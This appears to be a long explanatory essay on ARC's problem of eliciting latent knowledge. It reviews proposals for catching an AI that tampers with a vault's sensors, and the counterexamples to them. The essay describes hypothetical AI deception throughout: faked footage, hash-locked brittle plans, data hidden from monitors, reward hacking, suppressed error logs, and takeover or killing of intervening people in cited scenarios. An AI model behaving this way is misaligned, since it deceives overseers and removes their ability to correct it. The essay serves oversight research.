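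Their theorems also show how much ARC assumed in supposing that debate works. Training may never find the honest debater's winning strategy, even if one exists. In one constructed example, debaters who compete can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. The judge's errors also do disproportionate harm. In ordinary learning from labels, *k* wrong labels lead a good learner to make about *k* mistakes plus a smaller amount. In some debate problems, a learner would make at most *d* mistakes with a reliable judge, but *k* wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*.

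Experiments on debate judges have had mixed results. The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its main result. This is encouraging for human labelers, but their time is scarce, and a labeling procedure on a tight budget might have to leave most verdicts to AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 that compared four oversight games at a fixed gap in skill between overseer and overseen. Debate had the highest success rate, but the rates for all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

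*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate to train a model on verdicts from a weaker AI judge. It found that, with current models and methods, the debaters learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words per argument prevented this and kept training stable, but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. This is a problem for AI-assisted labelers, who most need help with knowledge that takes a long time to explain.

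All these experiments test whether judges reach the right verdict, and ARC had already granted that they do. Its counterexample would therefore stand even if the judges did well. If they did badly, that would mean real labelers are worse than the ones ARC imagined. A more direct test would be to train a predictor in some narrow field and then measure how much additional computation it takes to teach people what it has learned.

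### People who adopt the best model of the world

If gradient descent is the more efficient way to learn, perhaps people could use its results directly. This is the idea behind imitative generalization, in which a computer searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them make the best predictions. For example, a team might have to forecast river levels without time to study a century of records. The computer would try out many handbooks, scoring each on how accurately the team would have forecast past levels with its help and how believable the team finds its claims.

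For the vault, let *h* be a proposed change to people's picture of the world. As before, *b* is the early footage, *a* the actions and *v* the later footage, with a number *i* for each past case. One way to write the score is

ln *P*(*h*) + Σ ln *P*(*v*ᵢ | *b*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *h*).

*P*(*h*) is how probable people consider the change on its own. The other *P* is the probability that people who had adopted *h* would have assigned to the recorded footage. People can't try out millions of changes, so a model learns to predict how they would do with help from AI assistants. The search then looks for the *h* with the highest score. People adopt it, operate the vault with their new understanding and label the results.

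If this works, the labelers get the best picture of the world that a search can find within the budget, not just the best one that explainable science can reach. Their labels would then expose a reporter that reasons only with the results of science. Christiano and colleagues call the method even more speculative than debate and amplification, but they again assume it works.

The score rewards a picture of the world only for fitting people's sense of what is probable and for forecasting footage. ARC hopes the search will add what people need to know about transistors and leave concepts such as "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the best-scoring picture might not contain those concepts, or it might keep the words and change what they mean, which would be worse if nobody noticed. In the river example, the winning handbook might be a thousand pages of coefficients that forecast water levels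 very accurately but do not show whether a dam has cracked. Similarly, the labelers could predict exactly what the camera will show without being able to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

This is ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts in which the AI models the world and those that people use. In its announcement of the 2021 work, the Alignment Research Center named learning to map between the two as the core difficulty. Christiano and colleagues give several examples:

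- An AI might reason about atoms where people think of solid objects.
- It might predict society from abstract principles that never refer to what any individual wants or believes.
- Its concepts might be neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours, but so messy that people would hardly recognize them as concepts.

They worry most about the messy kind. In 2021 they pointed to large language models, in which researchers could recognize some of the internal structure but not much of the rest. They also acknowledged that these models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had found yet.

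A mismatch doesn't have to be permanent. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens who run our universe as a simulation give us its code, the computers to run it and the program that turns it into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules themselves. With the code, they might match its parts to everyday objects in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they saw it. ARC would like a procedure for recognizing the right match in any model the breaker proposes, but doesn't have one. Without it, the labelers have a model that predicts well but no reliable way to use it to find out about the diamond.

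### Logic and guesswork

As a matter of logic, each of these labelers has a simulator that fits well, but that simulator need not give wrong answers about anything that matters. To conclude that it does, ARC has to make three guesses about the world: that the predictor knows something useful for tampering that people don't know, that this knowledge would take too much work to explain, and that the best available model lacks the concepts in which people ask their questions.

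A builder could challenge the guess about efficiency by arguing that groups of people doing science can perhaps learn anything that gradient descent can, about as efficiently. Christiano and colleagues accept this as a legitimate move that would undermine their counterexample, but they reply that nobody has shown it to be true and that it isn't clear how anybody would. Each time the builder asks whether people could learn a certain fact by some method, the breaker can answer "no", and the builder would have to find a contradiction in those answers.

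That reply wins the round under ARC's rules, but it is weak evidence about real systems. Nobody has shown the opposite either, and a builder who answered "yes" each time would be just as hard to contradict. To find out whether her own labelers would keep up, an engineer would have to measure the resources involved.

The three guesses also have to be true at the same time. If people already had the concepts they needed, the operator's labels would be enough, and if explanation were easy, nobody would need imitative generalization. This makes the clearest example of ontology mismatch, an AI that reasons about atoms instead of objects, less useful to the breaker than it looks. Christiano and colleagues think such an AI is unlikely, and that if it did arise, it would be an unusually good candidate for a case where science outperforms gradient descent, because scientists could track how the atoms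 make up the objects. The case against better-informed labelers therefore depends mostly on the messy mismatches, which are also the hardest to describe.

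## The case that hindsight, extra sensors and new experiments do not solve it

Labelers who know less than the predictor can still catch a theft if they check some evidence that the thief failed to fake. A thief who puts false footage on the camera may also shake the floor, scratch a window frame, or rely on a paper screen that falls down in a month. Labelers can notice these things without understanding how the thief fooled the camera.

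The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied to several proposals of this kind from Davidad, Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell. ARC found in them the hope that if an AI tampers with one sensor, some other sensor or experiment, which another AI could help people design, would show that something is wrong. It also found the hope that a plan to tamper secretly may look enough like a plan to tamper openly for people to recognize it.

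### Held-out sensors

A held-out sensor is an instrument that the labelers can read but that the predictor never has to forecast. Suppose the owner buries a seismograph under the vault floor, on a separate circuit from the camera. The predictor trains only on camera footage, while the labelers check both the footage and the seismograph trace before answering "Is the diamond in the room?" If a thief loops the footage and walks out with the diamond, the camera shows a quiet room but the trace shows footsteps. The labelers answer "no", and a reporter that imitates people who see only the footage wrongly answers "yes".

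The argument for holding out a sensor resembles the argument for a test set, the data engineers keep from a model during training so they can check what it has learned. A search that picks plans by how they look on camera does not select for plans that also fool an instrument outside its model. Even if the seismograph's readings never affected a label, the owner could secretly check them to see whether some other training method had worked. Maxwell, who proposed this, saw that it could fail if the AI's model came to include the sensor anyway, which he thought was more likely if engineers kept consulting the sensor while they revised the AI.

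ARC's counterexample is a better label simulator. The labels now come from *L*(*b*, *a*, *v*, *w*, *q*), where *w* is the held-out reading. The reporter doesn't receive *w*, but it can forecast *w* from the predictor's internal state and then predict what someone who saw everything would conclude. ARC thinks this need not take much more computation than the original simulator. If the predictor already represents a man walking across the room, forecasting how the floor will shake takes little extra computation. The search then avoids plans with footsteps and may settle on one in which a drone lifts the diamond out through the skylight.

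The simulator has to account for the seismograph. ARC suggests that the AI might notice the instrument, or learn from the owner's past behavior where he tends to put such things. If it isn't sure there is one, it can predict what a seismograph would record and assume that the labelers will see it.

In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center post, Maxwell replied that the owner controls what data the AI gets. If all the training data predates the seismograph and leaves out the owner's habits, the AI is unlikely to account for that instrument. Christiano agreed that removing knowledge would make a real difference. A model that knew very little about what people can observe might have to assume that they observe everything, and would then answer truthfully. But he doubted that engineers could remove enough knowledge without harming the model's performance, since a system that knows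 a lot about human civilization will know that people can build microphones. Such a system could account for every instrument people might plausibly own and still miss an invisible camera that nothing can touch.

Maxwell's reply also changes what the sensor is for. If the owner installs a seismograph after collecting the training data, its readings can't have affected the labels. He can only use it to check a finished system, and if he finds a discrepancy and retrains on it, the seismograph becomes part of the labeling procedure.

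Maxwell had another idea for keeping the sensor useful, which he called half-baked. Engineers would train a scoring function on cases where it has to rely on the held-out sensor rather than the camera. When they used the function to choose plans, they would always give it the same recording, in which the held-out sensor detects nothing. No plan could then score better by fooling that sensor, so its real readings might remain a good check. However, the function would be worse at telling good plans from bad ones, because it has learned to rely on the sensor and would receive the same reassuring recording even for plans that end in theft.

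### Hypothetical sensors

Engineers could try to predict the readings of many sensors that nobody has installed, instead of hiding one instrument. They would put a sensor at a random position in the vault, record its reading, then move it and record again. They would then train a model, which ARC calls Predict+, to forecast a sensor's reading from its description. In Maxwell's version, the description is six numbers, three for the sensor's position and three for its direction. Predict+ could then forecast the view from places that have never had a camera.

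Labelers could look at hundreds of these forecast views before judging a plan, and a search could find the views most likely to change their minds. A thief would then have to fool every camera that might have been there. This is stronger than the buried seismograph, because the AI gains nothing by working out where the real instruments are if the labelers also see forecasts for all the other positions.

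Shah suggested the same idea to ARC, together with a counterexample. In every training case, the description came with a real sensor. Predict+ could therefore learn to answer either of two questions:

- What would a sensor at this position show?
- What will the records contain, given that somebody typed in this description?

The answers agree whenever the sensor exists. But suppose the labelers ask for the view from a camera above the door, and the predictor can detect that no camera is there. If Predict+ has learned to answer the question about records, it treats the description of the camera as evidence of something odd, such as a typing error or a corrupted file, and its forecast may be nonsense.

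ARC thinks that a predictor with a good understanding of the world might well learn to answer the question about records. To answer the question about the camera, it would have to reason about a physically impossible situation, which nothing else in its training required. Making the predictor assume that the camera exists might not help, because it has strong evidence that the camera doesn't exist, and reconciling the assumption with that evidence could produce very strange forecasts.

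Maxwell pointed out that this failure would be fairly obvious, since static on a screen is easier to notice than a false answer from a label simulator. He also proposed using doctored training data to remove the failure. The engineers would film the room while one wall is bare, then mount a microphone on that wall and record the room again. They would train the model to predict the microphone's recording from the footage of the bare wall, so it does best by forecasting what a working microphone would record even when it can see that there is none. They could also have a robot arm damage a microphone, then replace the microphone and splice the recordings together, so that the model learns to forecast what an undamaged microphone would have picked up.

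Christiano answered that the model might learn to predict whatever process produced the doctored data. He thought that training a model to answer "What would an ideal sensor show?" ran into the same problems as training it to answer "What is actually going on?" In one of Maxwell's examples, engineers move tiny robots around the vault and write in the readings that an imaginary robot detector would give. This is much like the earlier proposal to have an operator label her own tampering, which had already failed because a model could simulate what she knew.

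ARC's other counterexample is tampering that would fool any sensor. ARC imagines an army of tiny machines that takes apart everything in the room and replaces it with fakes. If somebody broke a fake egg, the machines would imitate the sound of the shell and quickly make a yolk. In a more realistic version, the AI looks for sensors and tampers with any it finds. If there had been a camera above the door, the AI would have found it and tampered with it too, so the false picture may be the correct forecast of what that camera would have shown.

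A prizewinner in ARC's contest published a rebuttal. It proposes that a separate AI write instructions for building the sensor, and that engineers include them in the situation they give Predict+, instead of just describing the sensor. Predict+ would then forecast a world where somebody has built it. The engineers could test each design beforehand in scenarios where they know what the sensor should detect.

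The entrant argued that the range of possible sensors is large but finite, because signals differ in only a few ways, such as strength and wavelength. Some sensors could include an intervention, such as sending a bystander into the room and filming what happens to him. Another AI, the "terrifier", would look for the sensors whose readings were most likely to make people reject the plan, and would explain them in fewer than five pages for a committee to check. The entrant couldn't think of a case where the tiny machines would all become active before any small sensor detected them.

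The building instructions are a good answer to the worry about sensors that don't exist, because building a sensor is an action and the predictor already forecasts the results of actions. The instructions help less against an AI that looks for sensors, since it may find the new sensor before it has recorded anything useful. The entrant's claim that some sensor would always be early enough is a conjecture about physics and engineering, though it may be right.

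A finite list of sensors doesn't make their readings easy to understand, either. A committee looking at a microscope image of an unfamiliar machine gets five pages of explanation to learn whether it is dangerous, and may need more. ARC's rules require the builder to show that the failure is impossible, which the rebuttal doesn't do. But an owner who only wanted to make tampering much harder could reasonably try most of what it proposes.

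### Hindsight

Hindsight seems different from an extra sensor because it can reveal a deception that no instrument caught. For example, a jeweler may later identify a fake diamond that looked perfect at first.

Suppose the owner needs to know on Monday whether the diamond will still be in the vault if the AI carries out a certain plan on Tuesday. The labelers would judge the result in the spring. The engineers can still train on hindsight labels by using last year's plans, whose results are already known. But in training, the reporter has only the information available before each plan was carried out, and its score depends on the later label. The reporter therefore scores best by predicting, on Monday, what the labelers will believe in the spring.

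If the labelers will know the truth by the time they label, predicting their label gives the same answer as reporting the truth. Suppose a plan relies on a battery-powered device that feeds false footage to the camera, and the battery will run down in a week. The labelers will then know about the theft, so the label simulator answers "gone" on Monday and the search rejects the plan. Delaying the labels helps whenever the tampering wears off or leaves traces that somebody will later find and understand.

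Now suppose that 2% of tampering never comes to light, and that half of whatever remains of the other 98% comes to light each week. If *f* is the share that lasts, the share that still fools the labelers after *D* weeks is

*f* + (1 − *f*)/2^*D*.

With *f* at 2%, this comes to 51% after one week, 8% after four weeks and 2.1% after ten. Waiting another year would lower it by only a tenth of a percentage point. The first few weeks remove most of the errors, and further delay mainly leaves the engineers without labels for their newest systems. The search will also have learned to avoid plans that fail within ten weeks, so any tampering it still selects is likely to last.

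Delay also fails if the labelers can't find out or report what happened. They can judge only what reaches them in the spring, so a plan that falsifies the jeweler's report will get a good label. So will a plan that replaces the labelers with people who write "present" every time. A longer wait gives the fake more time to be exposed, but it also gives the thief more time to arrange either of these.

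What people will believe can be settled before the facts are. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first alters the camera to always show a diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once he has altered the camera, it is clear that nobody will believe he stole the diamond, even though nobody can yet say whether he will. A reporter that predicts what people will believe can therefore answer "not stolen" while the theft is still undecided.

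### A story about better and better checks

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) had already described what might happen when people keep adding later checks. "Outer" means that the fault lies in what the training rewards. In the story, machine-learning systems run factories, invest money and design military drones. Their work soon becomes too complicated for people to assess directly, so people judge it by its results.

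In one early failure, a financial advisor puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. In another, a factory colludes with its auditors to fake excellent earnings. In a third, drones in a war game let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt communications to make everything look fine.

In the story, all of these are easy to fix. A system caught committing fraud gets a large penalty, corrected audit figures replace the old ones, and commanders check the city by satellite as well as by radio. The systems learn to treat early results as signs of the real goal, which includes making sure that "nothing looks fishy next year." People then audit the auditors and install so many cameras that a hundred other links are watching for every damaged one.

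These checks work for a long time. The systems forecast and avoid catastrophes that would show up on camera. But the world behind the cameras changes faster than people can follow. Machines eventually build the sensors and the communications networks, and other machines maintain the rules that hold them all accountable.

People also train watchdog systems to warn them of hidden dangers, and at first some of the warnings lead to real improvements. Later, people can no longer tell real dangers from invented ones, because a system trained to frighten them always finds something frightening. Some auditors report no problem, while more skeptical ones always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in a way people would understand. The contest entrant's committee would face the same difficulty with the terrifier.

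In the end, machines disable the sensors, replace the training data with data that always shows good outcomes, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. None of this appears in any report. By then, people can build better sensors only by recognizing good new ideas for them, and they can't do that nearly fast enough.

This story isn't evidence that events will go this way. Christiano describes it as a case where alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expects, and he puts it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also thinks slower progress would make the situation significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have more time to solve the problem. The story does establish that a long record of successful checks is compatible with a failure that none of them detects, since the checks have removed every plan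 they could detect.

### Penalties that arrive too late

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes an imaginary company, Magma, and its AI model, Alex. Magma rewards Alex for work that people rate as good or that scores well on automatic measures. When researchers later discover that a rewarded action was harmful, they change the reward to a large penalty. The penalty is a hindsight label on an action instead of an answer.

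Cotra expects these corrections to greatly reduce the bad behavior that researchers can detect. But they also favor patience, because Alex earns the most reward by avoiding any action that people might discover and punish later. A successful seizure of power is an exception, because if Alex takes over before Magma's engineers understand its plan, they will no longer control the reward and can't enter a penalty.

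Several of Magma's precautions aim to improve the judges. An appendix to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* considers a series of judges. Alex talks to third graders while sixth graders judge its honesty, then to sixth graders while ninth graders judge, and then to ninth graders while twelfth graders judge. Alex might learn from this that somebody better informed is always watching, and that it is safest to be honest every time.

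Cotra thinks the series would stop some kinds of deception, but Alex would understand that the series has to end somewhere. Magma can employ only so many experts, and Alex could always behave as if the best of them were judging it. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, with its brightest scholars as the final judges, Alex would still have received more reward for telling them what they believed about the solar system.

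This is the regress again, with an added guess about how a model will extrapolate. The hopeful guess is that Alex learns the pattern of the series and continues it past the last judge, while Cotra guesses that Alex learns where the series ends. We can't tell from the ratings which guess is right, because no rating comes from beyond the last judge.

Suppose Alex edits the log of its predictions after seeing the results. The higher reward comes immediately and reinforces whatever led Alex to try the edit. The penalty comes later, and only if someone finds out, so Cotra suspects it may not be enough to undo that reinforcement. But if Alex cares about more than its short-term reward, the prospect of a later penalty might deter it from such obvious cheating. Cotra is unsure how often Alex would cheat this way while still in the laboratory.

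Cotra's argument depends on the strong assumptions that the company races to build the most powerful model it can, that training on human feedback produces a very capable planner, and that the company takes only obvious precautions. She does not claim that these assumptions are true, and she isn't confident in her conclusion even if they are. Her case also differs from the vault, where the reporter only answers questions and doesn't plan. In the vault, the search selects patient plans by looking for ones that will still have a good label in the spring.

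Researchers can't learn which kind of model they have just by counting late discoveries of bad behavior. If the count falls year after year, the corrections may be making the model honest, but Cotra points out that the count would also fall if the model were learning to anticipate the tests.

### New experiments

A thief can prepare for sensors already in the building, but he may be less prepared for an experiment that somebody thinks of afterwards. Davidad and Kumar made proposals along these lines. In their strongest form, a second AI has to design an experiment that would disprove the owner's belief that the diamond is safe. One experiment is enough, such as the x-ray of the empty room, and the owner can carry it out himself.

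ARC's first objection is that there may be no such experiment. The AI may have tampered with the instruments that would record the result, in a way that no sequence of actions can repair. It may also have tampered with the equipment for carrying out the experiment, so that the second AI proposes an x-ray but the owner sees something else.

The owner could try to prevent this by using the same sensors and motors that the vault's AI depends on. Any damage to them would then be damage to the AI. ARC sees several ways around this:

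- The AI may have built other tools, or copies of itself, and no longer need the original equipment.
- It could make the camera produce harmless-looking video that still carries the information it needs, hidden in the data.
- In some situations it might have reason to tamper even at a cost to its own abilities.

The other objection is that the experiment itself might involve tampering. An AI that gets credit for showing the owner something alarming could make the alarming thing happen. If it can do this whether or not anything is wrong in the vault, the owner learns nothing from its success. He could insist on experiments simple enough for him to understand, but then he would be trying to outwit a very powerful manipulator.

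He might instead compare how long the experiments take. Uncovering a trick that is already in place could be quicker than staging a new one. If so, he should worry more about a vault where a short sequence of actions makes something look wrong than about one where only a long sequence does.

ARC tests this rule with an invented formula. Suppose that when the AI spends 10*N* + 100 steps tampering with the sensors, undoing the work and revealing the problem takes *N* steps. Tampering then takes the AI at least about 100 steps, so staging a false alarm in a vault whose sensors haven't been tampered with also takes roughly 100.

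| Vault | Steps spent tampering | Steps until something looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | About 100 |
| Tampering with *N* = 10 | 200 | 10 |
| Tampering with *N* = 200 | 2,100 | 200 |

The rule works when there is little tampering, because something looks wrong after 10 steps, far sooner than in an honest vault. But after 2,100 steps of tampering, uncovering the trick takes 200 steps, twice as long as staging a false alarm in an honest vault. As long as the tampering also blocks quicker ways of staging a false alarm, the worst vault looks safer than the honest one. The two look about equally safe at *N* = 100, or 1,100 steps of tampering. If the owner used this rule to choose between plans, it would favor those that tamper for longer than that.

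This result depends on the formula. If undoing the work never took more than 50 steps, however long the AI had spent on it, the rule would catch every case. ARC gives no reason to think real tampering follows either pattern. The example shows only that the rule can fail. To use the rule, an owner would need to know how quickly tampering becomes harder to undo.

### Comparing covert tampering with visible tampering

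The last proposal relies on the fact that anyone who puts a false picture on the camera has to specify that picture at some point. The owner could change that specification slightly in the plan and run the predictor to see what the camera would show. If the predicted picture is a diamond floating upside down in mid-air, the original plan was almost certainly tampering with the camera too. The owner can conclude this without knowing how either version of the plan works.

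He could also stop a plan halfway. A plan that ends by disabling every instrument may first reach a stage where the instruments still work and something is clearly about to go wrong. An experiment at that stage might reveal things that could not be detected at the end.

ARC's counterexample is a brittle plan, one that fails if anything in it changes. In the extreme case, the AI first computes a hash of its next 50,000 actions. A hash is a short code calculated from a longer piece of data, and even a small change to the data almost always changes the code. The AI then installs a device that cuts power to the AI's motors unless the actions it takes produce the same hash.

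Suppose action 34,279 is the one that specifies the false picture. If the owner changes it, the device cuts the power and no tampering happens. He is looking for a similar plan that tampers openly, but every similar plan does nothing.

The device is contrived, but ARC also describes a more natural kind of brittleness. In a chaotic environment, changing the action at step 17 may alter which actions are possible at step 140. The AI would then have to prepare differently from the start in order to show a different picture at the end. Two plans could be variations on one idea to the AI and still look entirely different to a person comparing them action by action.

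The owner could reject every brittle plan. This would rule out the hash device, which has no obvious honest use. But in a chaotic environment many honest plans would also be brittle, and he would lose them. If he keeps those plans and rejects only the tampering he can recognize by its resemblance to open tampering, brittle tampering will still get through.

ARC accepts that the hopes about extra evidence and about resemblance may both hold in practice. It doubts that anyone expected the proposals to survive every counterexample. It claims only that these failures are possible and does not estimate how likely they are.

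## The case that enough independent checks can work

The labels can be wrong about some plans, as long as the disagreement set, the cases in which the labels differ from the truth, is so small that the vault owner's search is unlikely to land in it. If the checks fail for unrelated reasons, a few mediocre sensors and delays can together make a very good check.

### Five sensors and a million plans

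Suppose the vault has five sensors, and each independently misses 10% of harmful plans, meaning plans that lose the diamond. The owner rejects any plan that sets off a sensor, so a harmful plan gets through only if all five miss it. The probability of that is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

A search through 1,000,000 harmful plans should still expect to find 10 that fool every sensor. But three more sensors of the same quality would bring the expected number down to 0.01. In general, if each of *k* sensors misses a share *p* of harmful plans, a search through *N* of them expects to find

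*N* × *p*^*k*

that fool every sensor. With *p* at 10%, one extra sensor makes up for a search ten times as large. The regress would continue, but each new label simulator would give false answers so rarely that the owner might never meet one.

The rule for combining the sensors also matters. If each of the five sensors raises a false alarm on 10% of safe plans, an owner who rejects a plan on a single alarm rejects 41% of the safe ones. A majority vote would reject fewer safe plans, but a harmful plan would have to get past only three sensors. About 0.86% of harmful plans would do so, 856 times as many as under the single-alarm rule. An owner with plenty of safe plans to choose from can use the stricter rule.

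It is harder to ensure that the sensors are independent. Suppose that 1 harmful plan in 1,000 works by corrupting the computer that records all five readings. Each sensor still misses 10% of harmful plans overall, so testing the sensors one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. But about 1,010 of the million harmful plans now get through, and using ten sensors would only reduce that to 1,000.

### How the search changes the odds

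These figures are for a search that picks plans at random, but a search that looks for high scores can do much better. A lock with five dials of ten digits each has 100,000 combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 50 tries.

The search can also fool sensors one at a time if a plan's score rises with every sensor that shows nothing wrong. It can find a way to fool the camera, keep it, and start on the seismograph. At about 10 tries per sensor, it needs about 50 tries to fool all five, as long as the tricks don't interfere with each other. Five more sensors would then add another 50 tries, rather than making the task 100,000 times harder as in the calculation above.

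The owner can try to deny the search this feedback by hiding the sensor readings from it. The Alignment Research Center's objection to such held-out sensors is that a reporter trained on labels that use their readings may learn to predict them. If that reporter gives a probability that the diamond is safe, the search can use every small rise in that probability as feedback.

The risk also depends on how the AI chooses among the plans that pass. Suppose 1,000,000 safe plans pass all five sensors, along with the 10 harmful ones. If the AI picks one of these at random, the chance of a harmful plan is about 1 in 100,000. If it instead picks the plan with the best-looking footage, and false footage looks slightly better than real footage, it picks a harmful plan every time, even though the sensors are the same.

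### When feedback from elsewhere is enough

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked what an AI system can learn from a signal that may be wrong. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In their model, the system moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward. The two rewards differ in corrupt states. One of their examples is a boat-racing AI that earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race. They measured failure by regret, which is how much less true reward a system collects than one that knew the facts from the start.

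The argument begins with a no-free-lunch theorem. If any pattern of true rewards and corruption is possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which a true reward of 0.8 becomes 0.2 and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The system can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Over 100 steps, its true rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to 100, so earning 90 in one means earning 10 in the other.

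In the paper's example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward. It could bake cakes instead, but it can't tell whether the reward for cakes is the false one. Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, since unrestricted corruption removes any connection between what the system observes and what is true. But the theorem does mean that anyone who relies on checks has to assume something about how they fail.

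Assuming that failures are rare isn't enough. Everitt and colleagues next suppose that only a few states are corrupt, that good states are common, and that the system can reach any state and stay in it. Even then, a system that maximizes observed reward can have almost the worst possible regret. With 1,000 states that might be corrupt, its regret could be 0.999 out of a possible 1 at every step.

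A system that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can do just as badly. After exploring, it settles in whichever state seems best on the evidence, and that state may be corrupt. It observes each state's reward only from inside that state, so it gets no evidence that contradicts a false reading.

The remedy is to learn about a state from other states. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should be in the shower. Everitt and colleagues prove that a system can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states, where *q* is the largest number of states that might be corrupt. If *q* is 2, five states are enough, because at most two of the reports are false and at least three give the true reward.

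Their smallest example has two states, at most one of which is corrupt. Suppose each state reports that the first state's reward is 0 and the second's is 1. Both rewards must be true, because if either were false, both states would be corrupt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state shows only its own reward, so the system can rule out just one of the four possible combinations of true rewards.

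The theorem is good formal support for independent checks, and it requires only a limit on how many checks can fail, without any probabilities. But the limit has to hold whatever the AI does. If the vault's AI can tamper with three of five vantage points, it can decide the majority vote. The theorem also assumes that an observer in an uncorrupted state reports the true reward exactly. People who don't know about the attack on the transistors would misjudge the reward from every vantage point, so a majority vote among them would also be wrong. Everitt and colleagues intend their assumption for faulty sensors and say that other assumptions probably suit human misjudgment better.

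They think careful human evaluations, given when the system is back in the laboratory, could realistically meet the conditions. Stories could too, since they can describe any state from almost anywhere. Watching an expert at work often would not, because the expert's actions mainly give information about states that are easy to reach.

For a system without such feedback, they suggest a less aggressive quantilising agent, which picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, the best threshold is about 0.97. At least 3.2% of states reach that threshold, so at most about 1 in 32 of the states that do is corrupt, and the average regret is at most 0.06. Under the same conditions, the systems that maximize could have a regret close to 1.

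Random choice helps because the corrupt states in the paper's examples are the ones the system prefers. If corruption were random, choosing at random would gain nothing. The agent also has to randomize over the right things. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which many different actions lead to the same corrupt state, so a system that sometimes acts at random still spends nearly all its time there. Similarly, if most of the plans that pass the vault's sensors rely on the same false footage, a random pick among plans will probably rely on it too. The method works best when there are many safe plans, and there may be few when skilled thieves attack the vault.

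### Knowing what the evaluator believed

An evaluator's mistakes do less harm if the engineers know what she believed when she made them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out how much this knowledge helps in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare examples of an AI's behavior and training steers the AI towards what they prefer. In their examples, an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. If she takes a log without errors as a good sign, training teaches the assistant to hide error messages.

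Lang and colleagues prove that when ordinary RLHF settles on behavior worse than the best available, the assistant shows at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, it makes the evaluator overestimate its work. In overjustification, it serves her less well so that she won't underestimate its work, for instance by printing long logs she doesn't want to read.

Suppose the engineers know exactly what the evaluator believes after each observation. Let *G* give the true value of every possible course of events. Let *B* be a table with one row per observation, listing the probability she then gives to each course of events. Her feedback depends only on *B*·*G*, the value she expects on average after each observation. If *B*·*G*′ = 0 for some other function *G*′, then *G* and *G* + *G*′ lead to the same feedback. The engineers can therefore recover *G*, up to a constant that affects no decision,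 only if zero is the only *G*′ that satisfies this equation and could result from assigning rewards to states. Lang and colleagues call the set of all *G*′ that meet both conditions the ambiguity.

In one of their examples, the ambiguity remains. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely and her feedback implies an average value of 5. Both might be worth 5, or the installation might be worth −90 without suppression and 100 with it. More feedback can't show which pair of values is correct, and an assistant that learned the second pair would have a strong incentive to suppress errors. In another example, the evaluator can't tell from a log with no output whether the assistant installed a package or skipped it, but knowing her beliefs is enough to recover *G*.

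Lang and colleagues tried this on small simulated versions of the two examples, using an artificial evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF found the best behavior in none of the four settings. A version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck because their theory predicted ambiguity there. They also prove that where no ambiguity remains, small errors in *B* cause only small errors in *G*.

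Lang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody really holds probabilities over whole courses of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe an evaluator who notices features instead. In their example, she reviews code and cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One of the four pieces of code she sees contains a vulnerability, which she misses. Since she never believes she is looking at a vulnerability, her ratings carry no information about how bad she thinks one is, and a system that rewarded vulnerabilities would fit those ratings perfectly.

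Engineers can correct her rating of the code with the missed vulnerability if she also rates a similar piece whose vulnerability she does notice. Suppose she rates the first piece 4 and the second −6, and the two are otherwise alike. Engineers who know what she believed about each piece can work out that a vulnerability lowers her rating by 10 points and correct the 4 to −6, even if she never discovers her mistake.

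In general, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed she saw in the examples. This is much easier to achieve than perfect labels, because the labelers can miss some cases of tampering as long as the cases they recognize cover everything that matters.

However, somebody has to know about the vulnerability that the evaluator missed. In the example of a thousand scenarios, only the predictor had any information about the last two thefts, so engineers could not have corrected those labels. The result also concerns what people value, while the vault's owner already knows that he wants the diamond and needs to find out where it is.

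Lang and Forré weaken the requirement that the engineers know the evaluator's beliefs exactly. The engineers can use a richer model of her beliefs, provided it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré propose building one from the internal features of large AI models, which would work if a linear translation from those features to the human ones existed and also matched her beliefs. That is a hopeful assumption about ontology mismatch, and the messy mismatches that worry ARC most might well violate it.

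### Hindsight in a simulated shop

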